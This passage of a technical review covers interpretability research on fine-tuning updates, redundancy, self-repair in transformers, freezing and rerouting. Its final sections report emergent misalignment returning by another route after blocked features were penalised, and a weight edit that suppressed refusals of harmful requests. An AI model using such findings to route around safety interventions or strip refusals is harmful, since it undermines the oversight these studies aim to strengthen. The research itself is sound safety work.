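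Ye and colleagues conclude that up to 90% of the parameter updates didn't add to the model's knowledge. This figure refers to the 20% of weights with the largest relative changes, which together held about 92% of the total relative change, not to 90% of the weights.

Ranking weights by relative change also favours very small ones. A weight that goes from 0.0001 to 0.0002 has changed by 100%, so it ranks above one that goes from 0.02 to 0.03, although the second moved 100 times further. The published shares of total relative change suggest that the ranking mostly picked out weights that started near zero. In one of the models, the top 5% of weights held 82.4% of the total, the top 10% held 87.1%, the top 20% held 91.8% and the top 40% held 96.5%, a rise of 4.7 points each time the number of weights doubled.

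That is what we would expect if how far a weight moved did not depend on its starting size. Weights are spread roughly evenly just around zero, so the $k$-th smallest has a size proportional to $k$ and a relative change proportional to $1/k$. The sum of these relative changes grows by about the same amount each time the number of weights doubles. If all the weights had moved equally far, the 20% that the researchers restored would account for 20% of the absolute movement, not 92%. The result is therefore weaker evidence against absolute movement than it first appears. The researchers also did not restore a random 20% of weights for comparison, so some of the benefit might come from undoing part of the update, regardless of which weights they chose.

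Some of the sudden failure at 60% may come from the model losing the answer format it learned from the training examples, rather than from losing facts. Restoring every weight would give back the pretrained model, which had not learned that format.

Ye and colleagues also restored whole layers, four at a time. Restoring the first four of the 32 layers cut accuracy to between 3% and 22% in four of the five models, while restoring any four between the fifth and the 28th had little effect. Yet the updates they classed as redundant were spread almost evenly across the layers and were slightly more common in the earliest ones.

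### When the largest changes carry most of the gain

Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, found much better evidence for ranking weights by how much they changed in training. They trained models to judge whether they knew the answers to trivia questions. The model answered each question in one prompt and judged whether it knew the answer in a separate prompt. It received one point for a correct answer and one for a correct judgement.

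They trained with an evolution strategy, which doesn't use gradients. In each of 750 rounds, the algorithm made 32 copies of the model, added different random noise to all the weights of each copy, and scored the copies. It then shifted the original weights towards the noise in the copies that scored best.

To measure self-knowledge, the researchers compared how often a model claimed to know the answer when its answer was right (the hit rate) with how often it did so when its answer was wrong (the false alarm rate):

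$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(\text{hit rate}) - \Phi^{-1}(\text{false alarm rate}),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. A model that makes the claim equally often in both cases scores 0, and one with rates of 69% and 31% scores about 1.

Park and colleagues then ranked all the weight changes by absolute size and added only the largest 10% to the original model, without searching for a better mask. The same method worked badly in RoBERTa when it kept only the largest 0.01% of changes.

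| Qwen2.5 model | $d'$ before training | With the largest 10% of changes | With all changes | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion weights | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 75% |
| 3 billion | 0.29 | 0.86 | 1.02 | 78% |
| 7 billion | 0.64 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 83% |

In the smallest model, performance rose quickly as the researchers added the largest 5% of weight changes and more slowly after that. Because adding large changes first might hide the contribution of small ones, they also tried adding the smallest first. The first 60% had almost no effect, and performance rose steeply only with the last 30%. The influential weights were spread across layers and types of component, so ranking layers would not have revealed this pattern.

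In these results, the largest changes were nearly enough and the smallest were not, but this may be only because the largest changes add up to more movement. If each weight's change is a sum of many random shifts, the changes should roughly follow a bell curve. The largest 10% would then hold about 44% of the update's squared length, and the smallest 60% only about 13%. Keeping just one of these groups would move the model that same percentage of the way along the full update.

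A random 44% of the weights would move the model just as far in that direction. If such a random set gave a similar $d'$, we could infer from the size of a change how much it moves the model, but nothing more about its importance. Park and colleagues didn't test random sets, so their suggestion that a specialised subnetwork might handle self-knowledge remains a hypothesis.

### Optimiser, task or number of weights?

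The three studies differ in almost everything that could matter.

| | Panigrahi and colleagues | Ye and colleagues | Park and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimiser | Mainly SGD | AdamW | Evolution strategy |
| Behaviour | Classifying text | Recalling facts | Judging what the model knows |
| Ranking | Absolute change | Relative change | Absolute change |
| Test | Keep the top 0.01% | Undo the top 20% | Keep the top 10% |
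| Result | Much worse than a learned mask | Accuracy rises | 75–83% of the gain |

The most important difference between the first and third studies is probably the share of the model's weights they selected, which was 10% in one and 0.01% in the other. A set of 10% has room for the useful weights and many useless ones, but in a set of 0.01%, even a few useless weights can take up places the useful ones need and ruin the result. The RoBERTa results fit this explanation, since the learned masks outperformed the most-moved weights by the widest margin when the sets were smallest. Both findings could therefore be true of the same model.

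The LLaMA results conflict with the other two less than they seem to, because the weights with the largest relative changes differ from those with the largest absolute changes. Undoing the top 20% by relative change may leave most of the largest absolute changes in place. The difference in tasks may also contribute. A model has already learned many facts before fine-tuning, and training can damage its recall of them, so undoing changes can repair that damage. In the self-knowledge experiments, the models started out poor at the behaviour and training improved it, so there is less to gain from undoing changes.

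The choice of optimiser affected the results in the RoBERTa experiments, but it doesn't obviously explain why the studies differ. Evolution strategies change every weight in every round, so we might expect them to spread changes at least as widely as AdamW does. Yet the largest 10% of changes still produced most of the new behaviour, perhaps because 10% is enough even when changes are widely spread.

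Of these experiments, only the comparison of SGD with AdamW changes one factor while holding the others fixed. A better test would use a single fine-tuned model, rank its weights by absolute change and by relative change, and try sets ranging from 0.01% to 20% of the weights. It would compare each set with a random set that has the same number of weights and the same total change.

### Compressing an update until the behaviour fails

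Researchers can also store the whole update less and less precisely, rather than keeping or undoing individual changes, and see when the behaviour disappears. David, Caillon and Allauzen (2026), in *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning*, did this with LoRA adapters for models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They trained each adapter once, compressed it to files of different sizes, and loaded each file back into the unchanged pretrained model. They scored each file by its recovery, the share of the gain from fine-tuning that survives, which they calculated from losses instead of accuracies.

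The behavioral rate is the smallest number of bits per value that preserves at least 90% of the gain. It depends on the compression method, so it doesn't give the true minimum amount of information in an update.

If the size of a weight change were a good guide to its importance, the best compressed adapter would be the one whose weights stay closest to the original. This was tested on Mistral-7B after training on mathematics problems had raised its accuracy by 61.5 points.

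| Compression method | Bits per value | Relative error in the weights | Gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two levels, including exact zero | 0.63 | 0.881 | 61% |
| Adaptive, may drop whole rows | 0.98 | 0.537 | 3% |
| Uniform, 1 bit | 1.02 | 0.563 | 86% |
| Adaptive, keeps all rows | 1.03 | 0.561 | 86% |
| Uniform, 2 bits | 1.97 | 0.314 | 99% |

The adaptive method assigns bits where they most reduce the error in the weights. Near one bit per value, it had a slightly lower error than the uniform method but lost almost the entire gain. To save bits, it had dropped some rows of the adapter's matrices whose removal added little to the error, but the model needed those rows. Making the method keep every row restored the gain, with a slightly higher error. The method in the first row of the table had a far higher error still but kept 61% of the gain.

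The adaptive method in effect treats small changes as unimportant, and this experiment shows that this can fail badly. David and colleagues attribute the result to differences in curvature. The damage also depended on location. It was greatest when precision was reduced in the last third of the layers, even though the updates were about equally large at every depth of the network.

The behavioral rate also depends on the model being fine-tuned. Preserving 90% of the gain from training on the same mathematics data took 0.41 bits per value in Qwen2.5-7B and 1.03 in Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

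The rate does track how far researchers can shrink the whole update and still keep most of the gain. Let $\alpha_{90}$ be the smallest multiplier on the update that keeps 90% of the gain, and let $\gamma$ be the fraction of the update's length that remains along its original direction after one-bit compression. The rate is then roughly $\alpha_{90}/\gamma$. For example, if $\alpha_{90}$ is 0.4 and $\gamma$ is 0.6, the estimate is $0.4/0.6 \approx 0.67$ bits per value. On 42 adapters for five models, the estimate's typical error was 0.068 bits, although the researchers had already measured those rates when they devised the rule.

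A model may therefore keep most of a behaviour after moving only part of the way along the update. This makes the self-knowledge study's lack of a random control more important, since the largest 10% of changes might reproduce the behaviour simply because they move the model far enough.

Large weight changes can also harm the model. David and colleagues trained an adapter for Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems with correct answers but with worked solutions taken from other problems. Accuracy on a standard test fell from 77.6% to 23.7%. When they heavily compressed the same adapter, accuracy rose to 82.9%, above the original model's. They then split such updates into 16 independent directions, ordered by size. The largest directions did the most harm, some of the middle ones helped, and the smallest had little effect.

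Even so, the largest direction, though harmful at its full length, was useful when shortened. In a related test averaged over three training runs, keeping only that direction gave 42.8% at full precision and 83.2% at one bit, which also shrinks it. The training data was corrupted on purpose, so it is unclear how often ordinary fine-tuning overshoots like this.

### Methods that treat size as importance

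Some training methods nevertheless use the size of an update to decide which weights to protect. Training a model on several tasks often improves its performance on some and harms it on others. To address this, Wang, Liang and Peng (2025), in *Not All Parameters Are Created Equal*, first fine-tune the model on each task separately and treat the weights with the largest updates as that task's core region. They group tasks whose core regions overlap, copy each task's core weights into one shared model, and blend the remaining weights. They then train this model on a mixture of tasks while holding the core regions of earlier tasks fixed.

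On several benchmarks, this procedure did better than training on all the tasks together or in stages. That is good evidence that the whole procedure reduces interference between tasks, but much weaker evidence that the largest updates matter most, because the grouping, the blending and the final training could each produce some of the improvement. Holding many weights fixed should also reduce forgetting somewhat, whichever weights they are.

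Selecting weights by update size could help here for a reason that has little to do with importance. Blending two models pulls their weights towards each other, and it changes a weight most when one task moved it far and the other didn't. Copying the largest updates without blending therefore protects the values that blending would distort most. To test whether update size also identifies the weights a task needs, researchers would have to repeat the procedure with core regions of the same size chosen at random or by a learned mask.

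Panigrahi and colleagues tried a related form of protection using grafting regions. They trained a model on QNLI and then on two other tasks, which lowered its QNLI accuracy from 88.0% to 67.5%. QNLI accuracy stayed at 86.5% when they trained only the weights in each task's grafting region, left out any that belonged to an earlier task, and reset the weights outside the relevant regions for each test. Protecting a few thousand weights per task can therefore prevent most of the forgetting, but the researchers didn't compare these regions with equally small ones chosen by movement.

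## How can a change be enough on its own and yet not be needed?

Suppose training raises two weights, $u$ and $v$, from 0 to 1, and a behaviour appears whenever $u + v$ is at least 1. Resetting either weight to 0 keeps only the other update, but the sum is still 1, so the behaviour survives. Each update therefore has a necessity of zero and a recovery of 100%. Resetting both weights gives a sum of 0, and the behaviour disappears. In contrast, the earlier model that multiplies $u$ and $v$ needs both updates, and neither has much effect alone.

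A researcher who reverted $u$ and $v$ one at a time would see no effect either time, and might conclude that the behaviour came from somewhere else. This can happen in real models because two parts both contribute all the time, as $u$ and $v$ do, or because a later part changes its output when an earlier one is missing.

### Overlapping updates in an image model

Liao and colleagues found redundant updates in CLIP, which classifies an image by comparing it with descriptions of the possible categories. They fine-tuned the last six blocks of its image network on 13 kinds of financial chart, and separately on flowers, satellite photographs and aircraft. They divided the updates into those to query-key matrices, value-output matrices and MLP blocks. For each group, they tested the model with that group's updates reverted, and again with only that group's updates kept.

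These tests cover all eight combinations of the three groups, apart from small differences in how they treat biases and normalisation weights. The table gives the accuracies in percent.

| Updates kept | Charts | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | 31 |
| Query-key | 42 | 39 |
| Value-output | 82 | 50 |
| MLP | 98 | 61 |
| Query-key and value-output | 97 | 62 |
| Value-output and MLP | 97 | 71 |
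| Query-key and MLP | 98 | 68 |
| All | 98 | 74 |

On charts, the necessity and recovery of the value-output updates, using unrounded accuracies, are

$$\text{Nec} = 98.5 - 98.5 = 0 \text{ points}, \qquad \text{Rec} = \frac{82.2 - 13.6}{98.5 - 13.6} \approx 0.81.$$

Reverting the value-output updates doesn't lower accuracy, yet they recover 81% of the gain on their own. The MLP updates recover 99% on their own, and reverting them lowers accuracy by only 1.4 points. These percentages add up to far more than 100%, so the two groups must correct many of the same mistakes. Of the 674 charts that the original model got wrong, 79% were correct both with only the value-output updates and with only the MLP updates.

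Keeping one group of updates means reverting all the others, so it also shows the effect of removing several updates at once. On charts, reverting the query-key updates lowers the score by 1.2 points, and reverting the MLP updates lowers it by 1.4. Reverting both lowers it by 16.3 points, about six times the sum of the separate drops.

Aircraft were harder, and every group made a difference. Reverting the value-output updates lowered accuracy by 6.1 points and reverting the MLP updates lowered it by 12.7, while their recoveries were only 43% and 68%. Only 25% of the original errors were corrected both by the value-output updates alone and by the MLP updates alone. One likely reason for the contrast with charts is that accuracy on charts was already close to its maximum, which left little room for a second group to improve it. Results on satellite photographs resembled those on charts. Reverting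 the value-output updates lowered accuracy by 1 point, and their recovery was 87%.

Liao and colleagues had predicted that reverting the value-output updates would reduce performance only slightly, and that these updates would recover at most 25% of the gain. Recovery exceeded 25% in all five of their experiments, which included a smaller CLIP model trained on flowers.

A group can have a high recovery without being special. The value-output matrices hold a sixth of the weights in the tuned attention and MLP matrices. In the earlier comparison with random selections, a random sixth of the updates in each layer recovered 55% of the improvement in loss on charts, compared with 75% for the value-output updates. On aircraft, the figures were 28% and 50%. Much of what the model learned was therefore spread widely.

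Because accuracy can miss a drop in confidence, Liao and colleagues also calculated both measures from the loss. Necessity is the rise in loss when they revert a component, and recovery is the share of the total fall in loss that the component's update achieves alone. Reverting the value-output updates raised the loss by 0.20 on aircraft but had no clear effect on charts (a change of −0.008, with a 95% interval that includes zero).

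The researchers also measured the margin, which is the score of the correct category minus the highest score of any other. Reverting the value-output updates lowered the average margin on every dataset. On charts it fell from 7.6 to 6.1, while accuracy stayed the same. In the example with $u$ and $v$, resetting one weight likewise lowers the sum from 2 to 1 without taking it below the threshold. The value-output updates were contributing to the tuned model's margin, but the other updates were enough to keep the answers right.

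These results come from one family of models and one fine-tuning method. Training more layers or using a different learning rate could spread the gain differently.

### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

In self-repair, later components make up for a missing one within a single run, without further training. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) reports a case in GPT-2 small. The task uses sentences that name two people, such as Mary and John, and then end with "John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Some heads detect that "John" appears twice, and others use this to steer attention away from that name. Three "name-mover" heads then attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

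When Wang and his co-authors replaced the name movers' outputs with averages from sentences about unrelated people, other heads began to copy the name instead. The researchers called these heads backup name movers because they hardly copy the name while the regular name movers are working.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured how well the backups work using the margin between the model's scores for the correct name and the other name. Removing all three name movers lowered this margin only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

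To check that the backups caused the repair, the researchers removed the name movers again but kept the eight backups' outputs fixed at their values from the intact model. The margin fell by a further 0.57. So without the backups' response, removing the name movers would have lowered the margin by about 0.85, three times the 0.28 drop from an ordinary ablation.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found self-repair in a much larger language model, a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, as it completed factual statements. They measured each layer's importance by its direct effect, which is how much the layer's own output raises the score of the model's preferred next word. They also measured it by how far that score fell when they replaced the layer's output with its output on another prompt.

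They expected the ablation to do at least as much damage as the direct effect suggested, since it might also disrupt later layers. For most layers and prompts, it did less damage. In one example, when they ablated the attention in layer 18, the attention in layer 20 contributed more. Later MLP blocks, which normally lowered the score of the preferred word, also lowered it less.

McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. The repair was partial, since ablations still lowered the score on average. It occurred even though the model was trained without dropout, a method that switches off random parts during training and might have made the model less sensitive to missing ones.

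### Where the repair comes from

Ablating a head can understate its direct contribution even if no other head compensates for its removal. Suppose a head adds 10 to the score of the correct word, and a later neuron responds to the head's output by subtracting 6. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 4. The ablation correctly measures the effect of removing the head, but that effect is smaller than the head's direct contribution.

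*Copy Suppression* (2023) describes a head in GPT-2 small that works like the neuron in this example. If earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared in the text, the head lowers that word's score, which makes the model less overconfident. When researchers remove the heads that do the copying, the suppressing head has nothing left to suppress. This loss of suppression accounts for 39% of the self-repair in one narrow task. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) traces part of self-repair to MLP neurons that oppose an earlier head in the same way. Another part comes from normalisation, because removing one component's output changes how strongly the model rescales everything else.

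*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) shows two of these processes in Pythia-410M. As ten heads that retrieve information from earlier in the text were removed one at a time, the backup heads contributed more and the suppression weakened. By the tenth removal, the suppression had almost vanished, so any further weakening could repair little more of the damage.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much of what looks like repair is this kind of released opposition. They asked four language models whether factual statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect on the answer. They changed the strength $\lambda$ of these neurons' signal in steps rather than just deleting it. At $\lambda = 1$ the signal is normal, at 0 it favours neither answer, and at −1 it is the signal for the opposite answer.

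Within that range, the contribution of a later component $r$ was close to a straight line,

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda,$$

where $\text{own}_r$ is the part that doesn't depend on the signal and $\gamma_r$ is the strength of the response. Ahmad and his co-authors call a component with a negative $\gamma_r$ a counterweight. If $\text{own}_r$ is 1 and $\gamma_r$ is −3, the component contributes −2 normally and +1 when the signal is gone. It appears to come to the rescue, although it has followed the same rule throughout.

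Of the 81 components tested, 68 responded reliably to the signal, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted to the components' contributions at three signal strengths also predicted their contributions at intermediate strengths fairly well. If a component were a backup that switched on only after a failure, its contribution would stay flat and then jump. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response.

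This account differs from the usual description of backup heads as dormant. Some of the evidence from GPT-2 supports it. The eight backups already contributed something before Gong and colleagues removed the name movers, and their contribution grew gradually as more name movers were removed. Ahmad and colleagues also found that seven of the ten heads they could test in that model were counterweights. But their main evidence comes from one true-or-false task, measured at a single word, so it doesn't rule out real backups elsewhere.

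*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) compares removing blocks of a vision model with disturbances of equal size that are unrelated to what the blocks compute. The amount of self-repair depended on what the missing block had computed, not on the size of the disturbance, so self-repair isn't a general reaction to damage.

### A second route through written reasoning

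A model can also have two ways to reach an answer, only one of which uses the parts that researchers removed. In *Matching Object or Relation?*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026) found an example in Gemma-4-26B, which accepts images and text. They showed it two pictures with the same made-up name, each containing, for instance, a large shape between two small ones. They then asked it which of two new pictures should have the same name. One had the same pattern with new objects, and the other had the old objects in a different pattern.

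The researchers used activation patching to look for heads that favoured the matching pattern. They then zeroed the strongest ones and repeated the test, with and without a prompt to reason step by step. The table shows how often the model chose the matching pattern.

| Heads zeroed | Direct answer | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Strongest head | 86.7% | 100% |
| Three strongest heads | 50% | 100% |

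With two options, guessing would score about 50%. The model needed the three heads to answer directly, but not when it wrote out its reasoning. Each word it writes becomes input for the next step, so it can describe the pattern in words and then compare the descriptions. The perfect scores with written reasoning also make it unlikely that zeroing the heads had simply damaged the model's vision.

Each figure is based on 60 judgements, from 30 trials shown in both orders. The experiment shows that a second route is available after the heads are gone, but not how the intact model reasons when it writes out its steps, since it might still use the heads.

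### Several adequate circuits for one task

If either of two parts is enough, a search for the parts that a task requires can return either one. An algorithm might remove parts one at a time and restore any whose removal breaks the behaviour. In the example with $u$ and $v$, if it tests $u$ first, it will discard $u$ and then keep $v$, which has become essential. If it tests $v$ first, it will end up with $u$. Either result is adequate for the task, but it doesn't describe the whole model because it omits the other part.

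Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found this problem in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. When a sequence appeared again in the prompt, the models had to copy the word that had followed it earlier. The researchers varied how common the words were and searched for the circuit three times under each of five conditions in each model, which gave 75 circuits. Their algorithm removed connections between attention heads and MLP blocks whenever this changed the model's output by less than a set threshold.

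The circuits for rare and common words contained different connections. To test whether the models copy these words in different ways, the researchers ran each circuit on words from the other frequency groups. Connections found with only one group generally helped with the others too. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most groups were enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Even repeated searches with equally common words gave different circuits.

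The researchers also checked whether their tests could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and used ablation to confirm that, in six of the models, the two rules relied on different parts. The same tests then found that the circuits differed in function as well as structure, so the copying result is unlikely to come from a failure of the method. The tests could still have missed very small differences or differences within a single component.

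These circuits are less arbitrary than the example with $u$ and $v$, because they share a large core. Only the connections outside the core depend on the search. The gates that Nam and colleagues trained on attention heads varied between runs in a similar way. We therefore can't conclude from one adequate circuit that the model needs the parts in it or that the parts outside it are idle.

### What further tests can settle

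Removing two parts together is the most direct test for redundancy. If $d$ is the damage from an ablation, the interaction between $u$ and $v$ is

$$I(u,v) = d(u,v) - d(u) - d(v).$$

A positive value means that removing both parts does more damage than we would expect from removing each one separately. This happens when one part can make up for the loss of the other, but the value doesn't show how. We can test whether the second part compensates by changing its output if we remove the first and hold the second at its normal output, as Gong and colleagues did with the backup heads.

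Liao and colleagues' results show how much the surrounding model matters. In the fully tuned chart model, they removed 56 directions in the value-output matrices that seemed to represent chart patterns, and accuracy fell by only 2.9 points. In the model that kept only the value-output updates, nearly the same removal lowered accuracy by about 31 points more than removing random directions did.

Continuous scores can reveal a contribution too small to change an answer. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) studies models that have to choose between what an image shows and what they already know. In Qwen-VL 7B, 21 heads favoured prior knowledge. Of the answers that changed when the researchers removed the whole group, 85.5% didn't change when they removed any single head. In PaliGemma 3B, the figure was 35.3%, and one head accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect. Yet even where the effect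 was spread out, removing single heads lowered the margin of the answer based on prior knowledge by 0.2 to 1.7 points.

Reversion and retention are most informative as a pair.

| Cost of reverting an update | Recovery from keeping only that update | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | The update carries much of the behaviour, and the others can't replace it |
| High | Low | The update is needed but works only with others |
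| Low | High | Other updates can do the same job |
| Low | Low | The update does little, or is one of many small contributions |

The last row remains ambiguous. Suppose a behaviour requires $u + v + w \geq 2$, and training raises all three weights from 0 to 1. Reverting one weight leaves a sum of 2, so the behaviour remains. Keeping only one update gives a sum of 1, so the behaviour does not appear. Each update therefore looks useless in both tests, although any two together produce the behaviour.

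A researcher could resolve this by testing every combination of parts, as Liao and colleagues almost did with their three groups. But $n$ parts have $2^n$ combinations, so the 144 heads of GPT-2 small have about $2 \times 10^{43}$. There are 3.8 trillion ways to choose just eight heads. Testing all 10,296 pairs is feasible, but it can miss a function spread over three name movers and eight backups, because removing any two heads leaves most of them in place.

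Gong and colleagues avoid most of this work by starting from a group of heads already known to matter. They measure the effect of ablating each remaining head, once with the group present and once without it, and rank the heads by how much the effect grows when the group is absent. For GPT-2's three name movers and 141 other heads, this takes 284 evaluations.

The comparison is necessary because testing one part at a time in the intact model can miss a fully dormant backup. If a head contributes nothing until the name movers are gone, removing it alone has no effect, just as if it had no function. Gong and colleagues' method ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When they started from other groups of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%, so the method was finding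 backups for the name movers in particular.

The method was much less precise on other behaviours. In 11 of 12 further tests, heads with higher scores tended to do more of the repair, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. The method also depends on choosing the right starting group, and it tests the remaining heads one at a time. If two backups can each replace the missing group, removing either one may still have no effect.

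## What happens when parts are frozen while the model trains?

When researchers freeze part of a model, they hold its weights fixed and train the rest. This tests whether training can produce a behaviour without changing those weights. Reversion is a harsher test because the rest of the model cannot adapt, as the experiments on ResNet blocks showed.

In the earlier model whose output is the product $uv$, resetting $u$ to 0.1 after training lowers the output from 1 to 0.1. But if $u$ stays at 0.1 from the start, training can raise $v$ to 10, and the output is correct. In general, if $F$ is the frozen part and $T$ is everything else,

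$$\min_{\theta_T} L(\theta_T,\, \theta_{0,F}) \;\le\; L(\theta_{\text{ft},T},\, \theta_{0,F}).$$

The left side is the lowest loss that training could reach with $F$ frozen. The right side is the loss after reverting $F$ in the fully trained model. The left side can't be higher, because the weights on the right are also possible with $F$ frozen. So freezing a part may raise the loss only a little even if reverting it raises the loss a lot.

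Training may take a long time to reach that minimum, though, or may never reach it. In the product model, the gradient for $v$ is proportional to $u$. With $u$ frozen at 0.1, plain gradient descent needs about 100 times as many steps to get within 1% of the correct output as it does when both weights can change. A partly frozen model that fails to learn something might therefore have learned it with more training.

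If a model trains well with a part frozen, training didn't have to change that part, but the finished model may still depend on it.

### Why frozen weights can behave differently

A frozen layer always gives the same output for the same input, but training other layers can change the input it receives. *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?* (2025) demonstrates this with small transformers trained from scratch on tasks that require induction heads. The heads formed even when the query and key matrices stayed frozen at random values, presumably because the rest of the model learned to give those matrices suitable inputs. The model failed when the researchers fixed the attention scores so that no input could change them. On harder retrieval tasks, the model with frozen matrices did worse than the fully trained one.

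*What Should We Freeze?* addresses the same problem in fine-tuning with Guarded Freezing, a method for choosing which weights to freeze so that a model keeps its old abilities while it learns a new task. The choice depends on whether the trainable parts can still affect the inputs of the frozen ones.

In some networks, researchers can cut every connection that leads from a trainable unit to a frozen one. The frozen units then keep computing the same thing, so it makes sense to freeze the units that contribute most. The method first gives each unit a capacity $c_i$, which is the typical size of its output multiplied by the size of its outgoing weights. Its removal-value is

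$$\Phi_i = \frac{N c_i}{E - c_i},$$

where $N$ is the number of units in the layer and $E$ is their total capacity. In a layer of four units with capacities 4, 3, 2 and 1, the scores are 2.67, 1.71, 1 and 0.44.

The test used VGG-8, a small image network that had learned to classify photographs and then had to learn digits. With 70% of its units frozen by removal-value and their incoming connections cut, its accuracy on the photographs was 57.3% after learning the digits. It was 52.1% with DEFT, an existing selection method, and 32.6% when all the weights were trained at a much lower learning rate. Accuracy on the digits was about 81% with either selection method. The benefit of selecting units by removal-value depended on cutting their incoming connections. When those connections stayed in place, freezing 70% of units by removal-value preserved less accuracy on the photographs than freezing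 a random 70%.

Cutting connections is much harder in a transformer, where every layer takes its input from the shared residual stream. Here Guarded Freezing scores individual weights by how much changing them would disturb the model:

$$\pi_{ij} = r_i^2\,\mathbb{E}[x_j^2].$$

This is the drift-value of the weight that connects input $j$ to output $i$. The weight multiplies the input $x_j$, and $r_i$ measures how strongly output $i$ affects the next computation. If two weights feed the same output but have typical inputs of 3 and 0.1, their drift-values differ by a factor of 900. The formula assumes that training would move every weight by a similar amount in a random direction, so the drift-value doesn't depend on how far any weight actually moved.

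In the main experiment, Qwen3-1.7B learned 150 invented facts over 40 passes through the data. The table gives its accuracy on the new facts and its lowest accuracy on three older multiple-choice tests, where guessing scores about 25%.

| Frozen weights | Old tests | New facts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.3% | 98.8% |
| Attention | 35.6% | 99.0% |
| Attention and a random 35% of MLP weights | 42.6% | 99.4% |
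| Attention and the 35% of MLP weights with the highest drift-value | 50.2% | 99.0% |

Before fine-tuning, the model scored 57.7% on the old tests. It could learn the new facts under all four conditions, so training didn't need to change attention or a third of the MLP weights. With attention frozen, the model still lost 22 points on the old tests, because the remaining updates changed the inputs to the frozen heads. A method that ranked weights by their gradients did about as well as drift-value (51.1%).

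Which weights were frozen mattered more in DINOv3, a vision transformer that learned to recognise three-dimensional shapes. With only attention frozen, its accuracy on ordinary images fell from 72.8% to 9.7%. Accuracy ended at 18.7% when a random 35% of the MLP weights were also frozen, and at 44.0% when that 35% was chosen by drift-value.

### When a blocked behaviour returns

Rerouting happens when researchers freeze, block or edit some parts of a model and the model learns or regains a behaviour through other parts. Unlike self-repair, it requires further training.

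A recovered score doesn't prove that the model is using another route. Training might have undone the block, or changed inputs might have caused a frozen part to produce the behaviour again. Researchers have to show that the original route stayed blocked to establish that there is another, and they have to intervene on the new route to identify it.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, did much of this for emergent misalignment, which is broad misbehaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow task. After they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with LoRA on 5,900 examples of bad financial advice, 40% of its answers to unrelated prompts were misaligned, compared with none before the training.

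To find what caused this, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a layer's activations into many features. They shortlisted the features at layer 20 whose activity had changed most, then strengthened and weakened each one. They kept 20 features that could both cause misalignment in the original model and reduce it in the misaligned one.

Next, they fine-tuned the original model again with a penalty on those features. For a feature that becomes more active with misalignment, the penalty is

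$$\lambda \cdot \max(0,\; z - z_{\text{base}})^2,$$

where $z$ is its activity in the model being trained, $z_{\text{base}}$ is its activity in the original model, and $\lambda$ sets the strength. If the original activity is 2, raising it to 5 costs $9\lambda$, while lowering it to 1 costs nothing. Features that become less active with misalignment have the reverse penalty.

Across six training datasets, a strong penalty on 20 features reduced emergent misalignment by 93% on average after one pass through the data. Performance on the narrow task fell by 4%, and the share of incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points. The researchers had found the features using only the financial data, so the datasets seem to cause misalignment in a similar way. Penalising random features, or features chosen only because their activity had changed most, gave partial protection at best.

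With longer training, the misalignment came back. At $\lambda = 3{,}000$, about 32% of answers were misaligned after two passes. With a weaker penalty, $\lambda = 1{,}000$, the rate was 21% after one pass, though that run used a slightly different learning-rate schedule.

Several tests indicate that training had produced misalignment by another route. The penalty stayed close to zero, so the blocked features had not become active again. Misalignment also returned when the researchers froze every layer after layer 20, so the later layers didn't need to learn a way around the block. Finally, the researchers used activation patching to replace the misaligned model's state at layer 20 with the original model's state for every word it generated, and the misaligned answers disappeared. The cause therefore lay at or before layer 20, but apparently not in the 20 blocked features.

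It is less clear which features had taken over. A second search at layer 20 found 20 candidates, whose average influence was about 60% of the original set's. Blocking these along with the original features kept misalignment lower during long training. But the combined set contained 100 features, and in other experiments blocking more features generally reduced misalignment, wherever the features came from. The patching doesn't identify the new features either, because it replaced the layer's whole state.

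There is also a small chance that the original features changed meaning during training. If so, the penalty could stay at zero even while the model used the old route again. The autoencoder still reconstructed the layer's activations well, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

### A behaviour that returned while the edit stayed

*Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (Glass, Tucker and colleagues, 2026) examined a weight edit that suppressed refusals of harmful requests. In five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, the edit lowered the average refusal rate from 90% to 6%. After 1,024 steps of ordinary fine-tuning, the rate had risen to 61%, although only about 0.1% of the training examples contained a refusal.

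Across all 20 runs in the study, training undid an average of only 0.4% of what the edit had removed or added. The average was about 1% in the runs where fine-tuning brought refusals back, and no run exceeded 2%. The share undone did not correlate significantly with how much of the behaviour returned.

This rules out the simplest explanation, that training reversed the edit. But Glass and colleagues didn't trace which parts produced the refusals, or test whether the refusals still depended on what the edit had targeted. Training might have strengthened existing parts that the edit didn't change, or created new ones.

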